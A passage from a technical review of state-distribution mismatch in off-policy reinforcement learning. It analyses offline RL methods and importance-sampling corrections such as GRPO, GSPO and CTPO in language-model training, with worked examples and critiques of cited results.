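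Extrapolation error of this kind probably explains little of the gap between OPPOSD and Off-PAC. The critic in both methods estimates only state values, using logged transitions weighted by the action ratio, so it never evaluates an action missing from the log. The behaviour policies also tried every action often, with probability 0.5 in cart-pole and at least 0.075 in the HIV simulator.

An agent can also reach states that the log does not cover. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists several ways this happens: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, the environment starts in a new state or makes an unlikely transition, or the environment itself changes. Reweighting the log cannot teach the agent how to act in these states.

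New data from the current policy does not always correct a critic's errors either. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) describes a tree of seven states in which the last states are visited least, so the critic corrects their values slowly. The targets for all the earlier states depend on those values, so the earlier values stay wrong too. The paper proposes DisCor, which gives less weight to critic updates whose targets are probably wrong. On six simulated robot tasks, it beat SAC's success rate by about 50% on average. The policy's state distribution, which is the right weighting for the on-policy gradient, can therefore be a poor one for training the critic.

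### Penalising the shift in states

Islam and colleagues studied the effect of old data by training DDPG, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and SAC on simulated robots while varying which part of the replay buffer the agents could use. In one test, an agent could sample only transitions that were at least a given number of episodes old. Performance fell as this minimum age increased.

In another test, the agents could sample only the most recent episodes. This reduces the mismatch in states, but it also often hurt performance, especially for two robots whose short episodes left little data in each window. An agent needs data from a wide range of states as well as data close to the current policy.

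Islam and colleagues attribute these results to the shift in states, but the delay test also keeps the critic from training on the current policy's actions. They themselves say that a mismatched buffer leads to a poor value function. The test therefore shows that old data does harm, but not whether the harm comes through the critic or the actor's state weights.

They then added their penalty on the difference between the behaviour and target policies' state distributions. With a growing replay buffer, the penalty improved average performance over five seeds for DDPG and TD3 on every robot they tried, and for SAC on two of three.

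For fixed batches, Islam and colleagues added the penalty to BCQ, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proposed to counter extrapolation error. BCQ uses a generative model of the logged data to keep the agent's actions close to the logged ones. One batch came from a fully trained DDPG agent, and the other contained all the experience a DDPG agent collected during training. They report that BCQ performed better with the penalty.

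This result is hard to interpret. A fixed batch contains no data collected by the learned policy, so the experiment uses the most recent part of the log instead, and the penalty compares newer logged data with older logged data. If a single trained policy collected the whole log, both parts have the same state distribution on average, and there is almost nothing to penalise. Any improvement there probably has another cause, such as the penalty's effect on the features that the policy network learns. The comparison makes more sense when the log comes from an agent that was still learning, because its behaviour changed over time, but even then the newest data comes from that agent and not from the new policy.

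They did not compare their method with OPPOSD because, they said, Liu and colleagues had tested only simple tasks. They also say that OPPOSD needs to know the environment's dynamics, which is wrong because the balance condition for the state ratio uses only logged transitions.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A simulator allows a clean test, because an experimenter can run the target policy often enough to measure its true state visits and action values. The test would train the same actor from the same log four times, once for each combination of critic (learned or exact) and state weights (the log's or the true ones).

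All four combinations are necessary. In the two-room example with aliased rooms, a behaviour policy that goes left half the time, and the critic that values down in A at 2.5, the derivative of the return with respect to the probability of pressing up should be positive.

| | State weights of the log | True state weights |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with the error | −1.575 | −1.44 |
| Exact critic | −0.45 | +0.36 |

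The agent moves in the right direction only if both the state weights and the critic are corrected. An experimenter who corrected only one would see no recovery and might wrongly conclude that the fault they had corrected did not matter.

An easier check is to compare the critic's prediction for the start states with the trained policy's actual return. If extrapolation error caused the failure, the prediction will usually be far too high. If the critic is accurate but the state weights are wrong, the prediction will match the policy's poor return.

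The three-state problem of Imani and colleagues uses an exact critic and shows that the wrong weights alone can ruin a policy. The comparison between OPPOSD and Off-PAC uses a learned critic and an estimated ratio in place of the true one. It shows that the weights affected the result, but it does not measure how much the critic's errors reduced performance. The comparison with SAC and ACER and the tests with delayed replay each change several things at once, so the causes cannot be separated.

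### Where current agents lose performance

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether agents fail because the critic is poor, because the policy makes poor use of the critic, or because the policy acts badly in states it encounters only after training. They trained critics independently of the policy, derived policies from those critics by different methods, and varied the amount of data for each stage. They did 15,488 runs on eight groups of tasks.

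Policy extraction, the method of deriving the policy from the critic, often mattered more than how the critic was trained. One common method, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those the critic rates above average. Another, DDPG+BC, changes the policy's actions to increase the critic's estimate, with a penalty for moving away from the logged actions. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99 on a simulated walking robot with exploratory data and the same critic training method.

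Park and colleagues then measured the policy's error, the squared distance between its actions and an expert's, on the training data, on held-out data from the same source, and on the states that the policy itself visited. In many tasks, when agents trained on a fixed batch went on to learn from new experience, only the error on the states they visited fell. That error was also the best predictor of performance. The agents had apparently learned about as much as they could in the logged states and failed in other states.

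This is direct evidence that the difference between $d^\mu$ and $d^\pi$ matters, but not that state weighting is the cause. The measurement does not show whether the policy acts badly in states that are rare in the log, where a state ratio could help, or in states missing from the log, where it could not. Neither AWR nor DDPG+BC includes a state ratio, and the study did not test one.

Test-time training, one of the remedies, does change the state weights. The agent continues to update its policy while it runs, with the critic fixed, on a mixture of logged states and the states it now visits. This moves the average over states in the actor's update towards $d^\pi$ without any estimated ratio. Test-time training improved on the original agents in many tasks, but it requires interaction with the environment, so it is no longer pure batch training. Park and colleagues also found that data with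 broad coverage usually produced better agents than data from a near-optimal policy.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training the actor on the critic's estimates moves it away from the data. They defined a region that should contain about 95% of an imitation policy's actions. After training, 6.8% of that policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two actors that had the same starting point but were also trained on a critic's estimates. The critics tended to assign these outside actions high values, as one would expect if extrapolation error were leading the actors to choose them.

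One alternative is to train the actor only to imitate the actions in the batch. When the agent runs, the actor proposes several actions and the critic picks the one with the highest value. Across 30 tasks, this raised the average success rate with one type of critic from 47.89% to 68.49%. The critic apparently already had most of the information needed for good decisions, but the usual way of training the actor did not make good use of it.

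The critic's errors still limited the method. On a task where a robot arm moves cubes, success rose from about 5% with one proposal to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. Extra proposals help the agent find good actions, but they also make it more likely to find one that the critic overvalues.

The method also avoids state-weighting bias in the actor, although Lin and colleagues do not present it that way. The agent chooses an action separately in each state, so no shared parameters force it to trade one state against another. The bias can still enter through the critic. If a critic represents rooms A and B identically and is trained on a log that visits both equally, it values up at 0.5 and down at 1. The agent then presses down, the same mistake the semi-gradient causes.

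Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, also found that how the policy is extracted matters. They trained a generative model to predict which states an agent will visit after a given action, so the model can estimate the value of any action once a reward is known. Improving the actor directly through the model worked better than first training a separate critic on the model's predictions. The model explicitly represents the state distributions of the policies that collected the data, but the method does not use these distributions to reweight the states on which it trains the actor.

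*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports a narrower measurement, the errors of two trained policies on an expert's states, most of which are outside the training data. The errors were 0.458 and 0.462 with one dataset and 0.560 and 0.582 with another. The differences between the policies are small, and the learned policies would not visit the same states as the expert, so these results are weak evidence of how much the mismatch hurts performance.

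None of these studies tests a version of its agents with corrected state weights. Together they show that policy extraction, critic error and unfamiliar states all reduce performance, but they cannot show how much of the loss comes from state-weighting bias.

### What leading methods correct

Most current methods for batch training do not correct the state weights. According to *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model-free algorithms typically make the critic conservative, keep the policy close to the data, or both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents BCQ and four other major algorithms as ways to control actions outside the data. The newer *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the critic with the behaviour policy's values and uses a penalty to keep the learned policy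 close to the behaviour policy.

These constraints can limit performance. Pure imitation largely prevents the shift, but as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes, it often cannot surpass the policy that produced the data. The right constraint strength is also hard to find. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the setting of one conservative method that kept actions closest to the data did not have the highest success rate.

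Keeping the policy close to the data also reduces state-weighting bias, though not reliably, because small differences in actions can accumulate into large differences in states. This reduction may be one reason methods without a state ratio work as well as they do.

The DICE family takes the state distribution into account directly. *FairDICE* (2025) describes the usual formulation, in which the agent searches over distributions $d(s,a)$ of states and actions instead of over policies:

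$$\max_{d}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\,r\,\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\left[\,f\left(d/d^\mu\right)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward under $d$, and the second is a penalty averaged over the logged data. The search includes only distributions that satisfy the balance of flows, so that some policy could produce them. The function $f$ penalises ratios far from 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a finite problem, the policy chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of $d$ in that state. Because $d$ covers states as well as actions, the objective also penalises a policy whose actions are close to those in the data but which ends up in different states. A constraint on actions alone would miss that difference.

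Estimating the ratio remains difficult. *Average-DICE* compared several ratio estimators with an ordinary off-policy critic that corrects only for actions. The task was to predict the reward of a fixed policy, which is easier than improving one. Most of the existing estimators did worse than the uncorrected critic. The paper's own estimator did best on most tasks, but lost its lead when the discount factor changed. Practitioners therefore have good reason to hesitate before adding a state ratio to an agent's training.

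## The same bias in reinforcement learning for language models

Developers use policy-gradient methods to train large language models, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The agents in the previous section learned from logs that other policies had collected, while a language model usually learns from text it generated recently. The behaviour policy $\mu$ and the target policy $\pi$ are therefore close, but small differences at each step accumulate over a response that can run to thousands of steps.

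### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending $a_t$ to $s_t$ gives the next state. The model receives a single reward $R$ for the whole response at the end, with no discounting.

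Only one sequence of actions leads to any given text. The chance of reaching $s_t$ under a policy is therefore the probability that the policy writes exactly those tokens, and the state ratio is

$$w(s_t) = \frac{\pi(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1} \mid x)}{\mu(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1} \mid x)} = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}$$

This product is the prefix ratio. Only one path leads to each state, so there are no other paths to average over, and the exact state ratio is as noisy as the product.

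If every $r_k$ is 1.001, the prefix ratio after 5,000 tokens is $1.001^{5000} \approx 148$. If every $r_k$ is 0.999, it is about 1/149. PPO's clipping would have no effect in either case, because it applies to each token's ratio separately, and 1.001 and 0.999 are both well inside the usual limits.

### The ratio in PPO and GRPO

PPO weights the update for each token by $r_t$. So does GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which does without a critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses. The advantage $A_i$ of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same $A_i$. Leaving out the clipping and the division by response length, the update from one response is

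$$\sum_t r_t\, A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

This is the Off-PAC correction, with the prefix ratio left out.

GRPO also has an error that Off-PAC avoids. Off-PAC's critic estimates the values of the target policy, but GRPO uses the reward of the response as written, and $\mu$ wrote the rest of that response. On average the GRPO update is therefore

$$\sum_s d^\mu(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)\, Q^\mu(s,a)$$

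with the old policy's state weights and the old policy's action values. This is the gradient of the improvement that TRPO measures on old data, so the guarantee for small steps applies to it.

### Where the two policies differ

Sampling text takes a lot of compute, so PPO and GRPO usually make several updates on each batch of responses. The first update can be on-policy, but by the later ones the policy differs from the one that generated the batch.

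Many systems also sample asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the weights. The responses then come from weights a few versions old. In systems such as Kimi k1.5 and AReaL, the weights can change during a response. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) argue that importance sampling remains valid in this case if one constructs a separate behaviour policy for each response.

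The third source is the use of separate programs to generate text, often vLLM, and to compute gradients, often FSDP. The programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on that order. They can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token with identical weights, which makes even the first update off-policy. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which ones are chosen.

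### Mismatch and training collapse

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues compared the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities for a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B. Some tokens had a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer. Training improved when they multiplied each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capping large ratios. In their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, they report that this truncated importance sampling also stabilised training when the sampler ran at much lower numerical precision.

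A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a group at ByteDance, described four failed GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base was trained to solve problems with tools. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. Rewards rose for a while, then the gradient norms exploded and the model collapsed. This happened both in the on-policy runs, which used all 1,024 responses in one update, and in the runs that split them into batches of 256, so the group suspected the software rather than the reuse of data. According to *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a later summary, the group found that the divergence between sampler and trainer also depended on the hardware, and was smallest on H20 chips, larger on L20 and largest on A100. The group has since revised its post and limited its claims to the runs that support them.

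These reports show that mismatch and collapse occur together, but a failing run could also cause the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient noise and mismatch grew together during training. In one run, the mismatch jumped between steps 350 and 400 as accuracy dropped. Lowering the learning rate reduced the mismatch, which rounding noise of a fixed size would not explain. The 2026 version of the paper warns that capping or discarding extreme samples can itself lead to collapse in long runs.

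*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence on cause. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM. The experiments trained a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the software was the only source of mismatch.

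| | vLLM after about 280 steps | vLLM at the end | VeXact at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation reward | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM it fell to about 0.4 when the update used the sampler's recorded probabilities, and to nearly zero when the trainer recomputed them. The sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities typically differed by a small amount, but the largest differences were close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Further runs with other random seeds and a Llama model gave similar results.

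Numerical mismatch can cause collapse by itself, but it is harder to tell how much of the damage comes from the state weighting. Wrong probabilities distort the current token's ratio as well as the prefix ratio, and they make the optimiser improve a slightly different policy from the one the sampler runs. In a small test with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their advantages indicated.

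The corrections that best matched VeXact combined a capped ratio for each token with a rule that discards any response whose accumulated mismatch is too large. The rule is a crude way to handle prefix ratios far from 1. However, the comparison has no run with the token correction alone, so we can't tell how much discarding responses helped.

Developers can also remove the numerical mismatch at its source. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the vLLM and TorchTitan teams, demonstrates a run on Qwen3 1.7B with identical arithmetic in the training and inference programs. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) nearly eliminates the mismatch for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model but increases running time by 25%. Neither method helps with reused or outdated samples.

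### Four ratios compared

The proposed corrections differ in which ratios they multiply together.

| Weight on token $t$ | Product of | State weights | Action values | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token (PPO, GRPO) | $r_t$ only | old policy | old policy in GRPO | low |
| Full sequence | all ratios in the response | current policy | current policy | very high |
| Length-normalised (GSPO) | all ratios, then the root of order $T$, the response length | neither exactly | neither exactly | low |
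| Cumulative (CTPO) | $r_1$ to $r_t$ | current policy | old policy if $R$ scores the whole response | between per-token and full |

Li and Liu (2025) prove that the full-sequence ratio gives an unbiased gradient when the reward is for the whole response. They note in a companion post that the ratio's variance still grows exponentially with length. Capping the ratio reduces the variance but adds bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off even for the standard per-token correction.

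GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes the geometric mean of all the ratios in a response and applies it to every token. For 5,000 ratios of 1.001, this gives a weight of 1.001 instead of their product, 148. This keeps the weights manageable, but a geometric mean is not the ratio of two probabilities. Its average is also less than 1 whenever the two policies differ, so subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the expected update, unlike with an exact ratio.

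CTPO (cumulative token policy optimization), which Zhang, Ye and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses the prefix ratio times the current token's ratio. Lei, Cheng and Tao had already proposed a prefix ratio in January. For CTPO's weight, which we can write $\rho_t^{\text{cum}}$, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\rho_t^{\text{cum}}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \left(1 + \chi_k^2\right) - 1$$

where $\chi_k^2$ is the variance of the single ratio $r_k$. Suppose every $\chi_k^2$ is 0.001, so that a typical ratio is about 3% away from 1. The variance is then 0.1 at token 100, 1.7 at token 1,000 and 147 at token 5,000. The full-sequence ratio of an 8,000-token response would have a variance of almost 3,000 at every position. Early tokens gain most from dropping the later ratios, and the last token gains nothing.

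The formula assumes that the ratios at different positions are independent. This is doubtful for text, because an update that changes how the model handles one topic changes many ratios in the same response. If large ratios tend to occur together, the true variance is higher. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the related prediction that the standard deviation of $\log \rho_t^{\text{cum}}$ grows as $\sqrt{t}$, and it fitted Qwen3-4B well at training steps 50, 100 and 150. That supports the assumption for typical responses but is weak evidence about the rare ones with huge weights, which dominate the variance. Their proof that the cumulative ratio varies less than the full one does not need independence.

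### What the cumulative ratio corrects

Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that the cumulative ratio gives an unbiased gradient. Their proof multiplies it by the true advantage of each token, $A_t(s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the text up to that token. The ratios after position $t$ then average 1 and add only noise, so dropping them does not bias the gradient.

The algorithm, however, replaces $A_t$ with GRPO's advantage for the whole response. That number depends on every later token, and the old policy wrote those tokens. Averaging over the rest of the response gives

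$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\rho_t^{\text{cum}}\, R\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right] = \sum_{s_t} d^\pi(s_t) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s_t)\, Q^\mu(s_t,a)$$

The state weights are now correct, but the action values are still those of the old policy $\mu$. The method drops the later ratios, which converted the old policy's chances of success into the current policy's. It resembles per-decision importance sampling, a technique from 2000 that weights each reward by the ratios up to the time the reward arrives. But in language-model training the reward usually arrives at the end, so per-decision importance sampling would keep every ratio.

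The two-room example shows the size of the problem if we treat it as a two-token response without discounting. The first token is the choice of room A or B, and the second is the choice of up or down. Suppose the old policy gave every choice probability 0.5, while the current policy goes left to A with probability 0.8 and presses up with probability 0.9 in either room. Under the current policy, A is worth 0.9 and B 0.2, so raising the probability of going left increases the expected reward by 0.7 per unit of probability. Under the old policy, A was worth 0.5 and B 1.

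| Weight | Derivative for going left | Derivative for pressing up |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cumulative | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Full sequence (exact) | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The cumulative ratio corrects the second token's update, but the first token's update still points the wrong way. One round of real training changes a policy far less than in this example, so both errors would be smaller, but they shrink at the same rate. A critic trained to estimate the current policy's values would remove the error in the first token's update, apart from the critic's own inaccuracy. Zhang, Ye and colleagues don't use a critic because GRPO doesn't.

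Differentiating the objective as printed would also give early tokens extra weight. The objective contains the whole product $\rho_t^{\text{cum}}$, whose derivative includes a term for each factor. Token 1 appears in the product at every position and token 8,000 only at the last, so the first token of an 8,000-token response would get 8,000 times the weight of the last, even when the two policies coincide. The estimator in the proof does not give early tokens this extra weight, so the code matches the proof only if it treats the earlier ratios as constants.

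### CTPO's results

Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The models could write and run Python code over up to five turns, with at most 8,000 tokens per response. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of competition problems with 32 attempts per problem.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9 | 6.1 |
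| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with fixed clipping | not tested | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

CTPO has the best average for both models, but the prefix ratio alone explains little of the gain on the larger model. With a fixed clipping range of 0.5 to 5, CTPO scored about the same as GSPO and only 1.1 points above GRPO. The other 3.1 points came from letting the range widen with $\sqrt{t}$, so that weights can lie between 0.78 and 1.65 at token 100 and between about 0.11 and 87 at token 8,000. The prefix ratio may help only when the clipping range is wide enough, since the fixed range clipped up to 20% of late tokens. Alternatively, the clipping schedule may matter more than the ratio. Running GRPO with a similarly adjusted range would help distinguish these explanations.

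Most of that improvement also comes from one benchmark. The wider range raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, from 55.5 to 65.0, and added 0.4 to 1.6 points on each of the other three. On the HMMT problems, plain GRPO scored 51.5 and CTPO scored 48.0. The scores have no error bars, so the advantage on the larger model could partly be luck. On the smaller model, CTPO won on all four benchmarks.

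### Selective importance sampling

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., July 2026) proposes leaving most tokens uncorrected. Its method adapts rejection sampling. At each position, it finds the largest ratio $M$ among the most likely tokens and accepts the sampled token with probability $r_t/M$. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1 and rejected tokens keep $r_t$. The method can be added to GRPO, GSPO and similar algorithms, and increases running time by about 1%.

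Taken alone, the accepted tokens follow the current policy, apart from a small error that arises because the method checks only the most likely tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that giving them a weight of 1 adds no bias, but that holds only if the algorithm discards the rejected tokens. In the first choice of the two-room example, the ratios are 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so $M = 1.6$. The method always accepts left and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1.6. It accepts right a quarter of the time, which gives right an average weight of 0.55 instead of 0.4. The result is a partial correction.

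Their theory has a similar gap. They first prove that, for one response, the difference between the full-sequence and per-token gradients is at most

$$|A|\left(e^{D} - 1\right) \sum_t \left\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \right\|, \qquad D = \sum_t \left| \log r_t \right|$$

For 5,000 ratios of 1.001, $D$ is about 5 and the factor in brackets is about 147. The paper then argues that selective importance sampling lowers this bound, because every accepted token contributes $\log 1 = 0$ to $D$. But this argument uses the modified ratios in the exact gradient as well as the approximate one. If the method accepted every token in a response, the new bound would be zero, although the true weight could still be 148. So the theorem does not show that the method brings the gradient closer to the correct one.

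The experiments are more encouraging. On four mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.05 to 52.59 with GRPO and from 52.44 to 53.54 with GSPO. With GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it raised the score from 51.29 to 57.66. The method doesn't use the prefix ratio, so it cannot have raised scores by correcting the state weights. The gains more likely come from weights closer to 1, which make the updates less noisy.

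### Weights measured during training

In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the full-sequence ratio in training and plotted it. They sampled from a copy of the model that they synchronised periodically. The average weight deviated from 1, which they take as a sign of mismatch that biases the samples.

But an exact ratio averages 1 however far apart the policies are, provided that the sampler can generate any response the current model can. A measured average that differs from 1 therefore suggests that the sample is too small to contain the rare responses with very large weights, or that the probabilities are inaccurate. It does not measure the bias from leaving the ratio out.

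Do and colleagues also note that most individual ratios are below 1 on text the old policy wrote, so the weight of a typical response falls as it gets longer. They expect this to favour concise reasoning. The average response did shrink from about 1,000 tokens to 700 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it grew from about 500 to 1,000 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the weights cannot be the main influence on length.

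Their method averaged 43.2 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 40.2 for GRPO and 40.5 for GSPO. The method changes the whole training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio. The result does show that training with full-sequence weights can work on responses of up to about 3,000 tokens.

### When small updates are enough

Li and colleagues describe the per-token gradient as a reliable approximation while the two policies stay close. The worst-case guarantee behind TRPO offers little support for this, because with a horizon of 5,000 tokens it holds only if an update changes fewer than about one token in 10,000. But actual mismatches can be much milder than the worst case.

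CTPO's clipping figures give a rough estimate of how much the weights vary. If the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution, clipping 20% of late tokens outside the range from 0.5 to 5 implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. About two thirds of the weights on those tokens would then lie between 0.46 and 1.5. If all of them did, leaving out the weights could reverse an update only where the states pulling one way outweigh those pulling the other by less than about 3.3 to 1. The distortion is real, but most updates would still point in a useful direction.

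Li and colleagues' results fit this picture. On Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO averaged 49.05 with its clipped per-token ratio, 48.13 without clipping and 47.26 with no ratio at all. Removing the correction for the current token lowered the score by less than two points, so the trained policy was probably close to the sampling policy, and the missing prefix ratio may also have had little effect. They also report that after about 400 updates the trained policy had largely converged and hardly differed from the sampling policy.

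*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that GRPO-style methods can tolerate off-policy data if the algorithm regularises each update and chooses the training data carefully. It interprets each update as a step on a surrogate objective that does not require on-policy data. The argument does not guarantee that arbitrary data will lead to the best policy.

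Small updates reduce the mismatch that the updates create, but not the rounding differences that caused the collapse in the VeXact experiments. Small updates also add up when a batch is reused many times. When Li and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 and then 16, accuracy fell for GRPO, GSPO and a third algorithm, with or without selective importance sampling.
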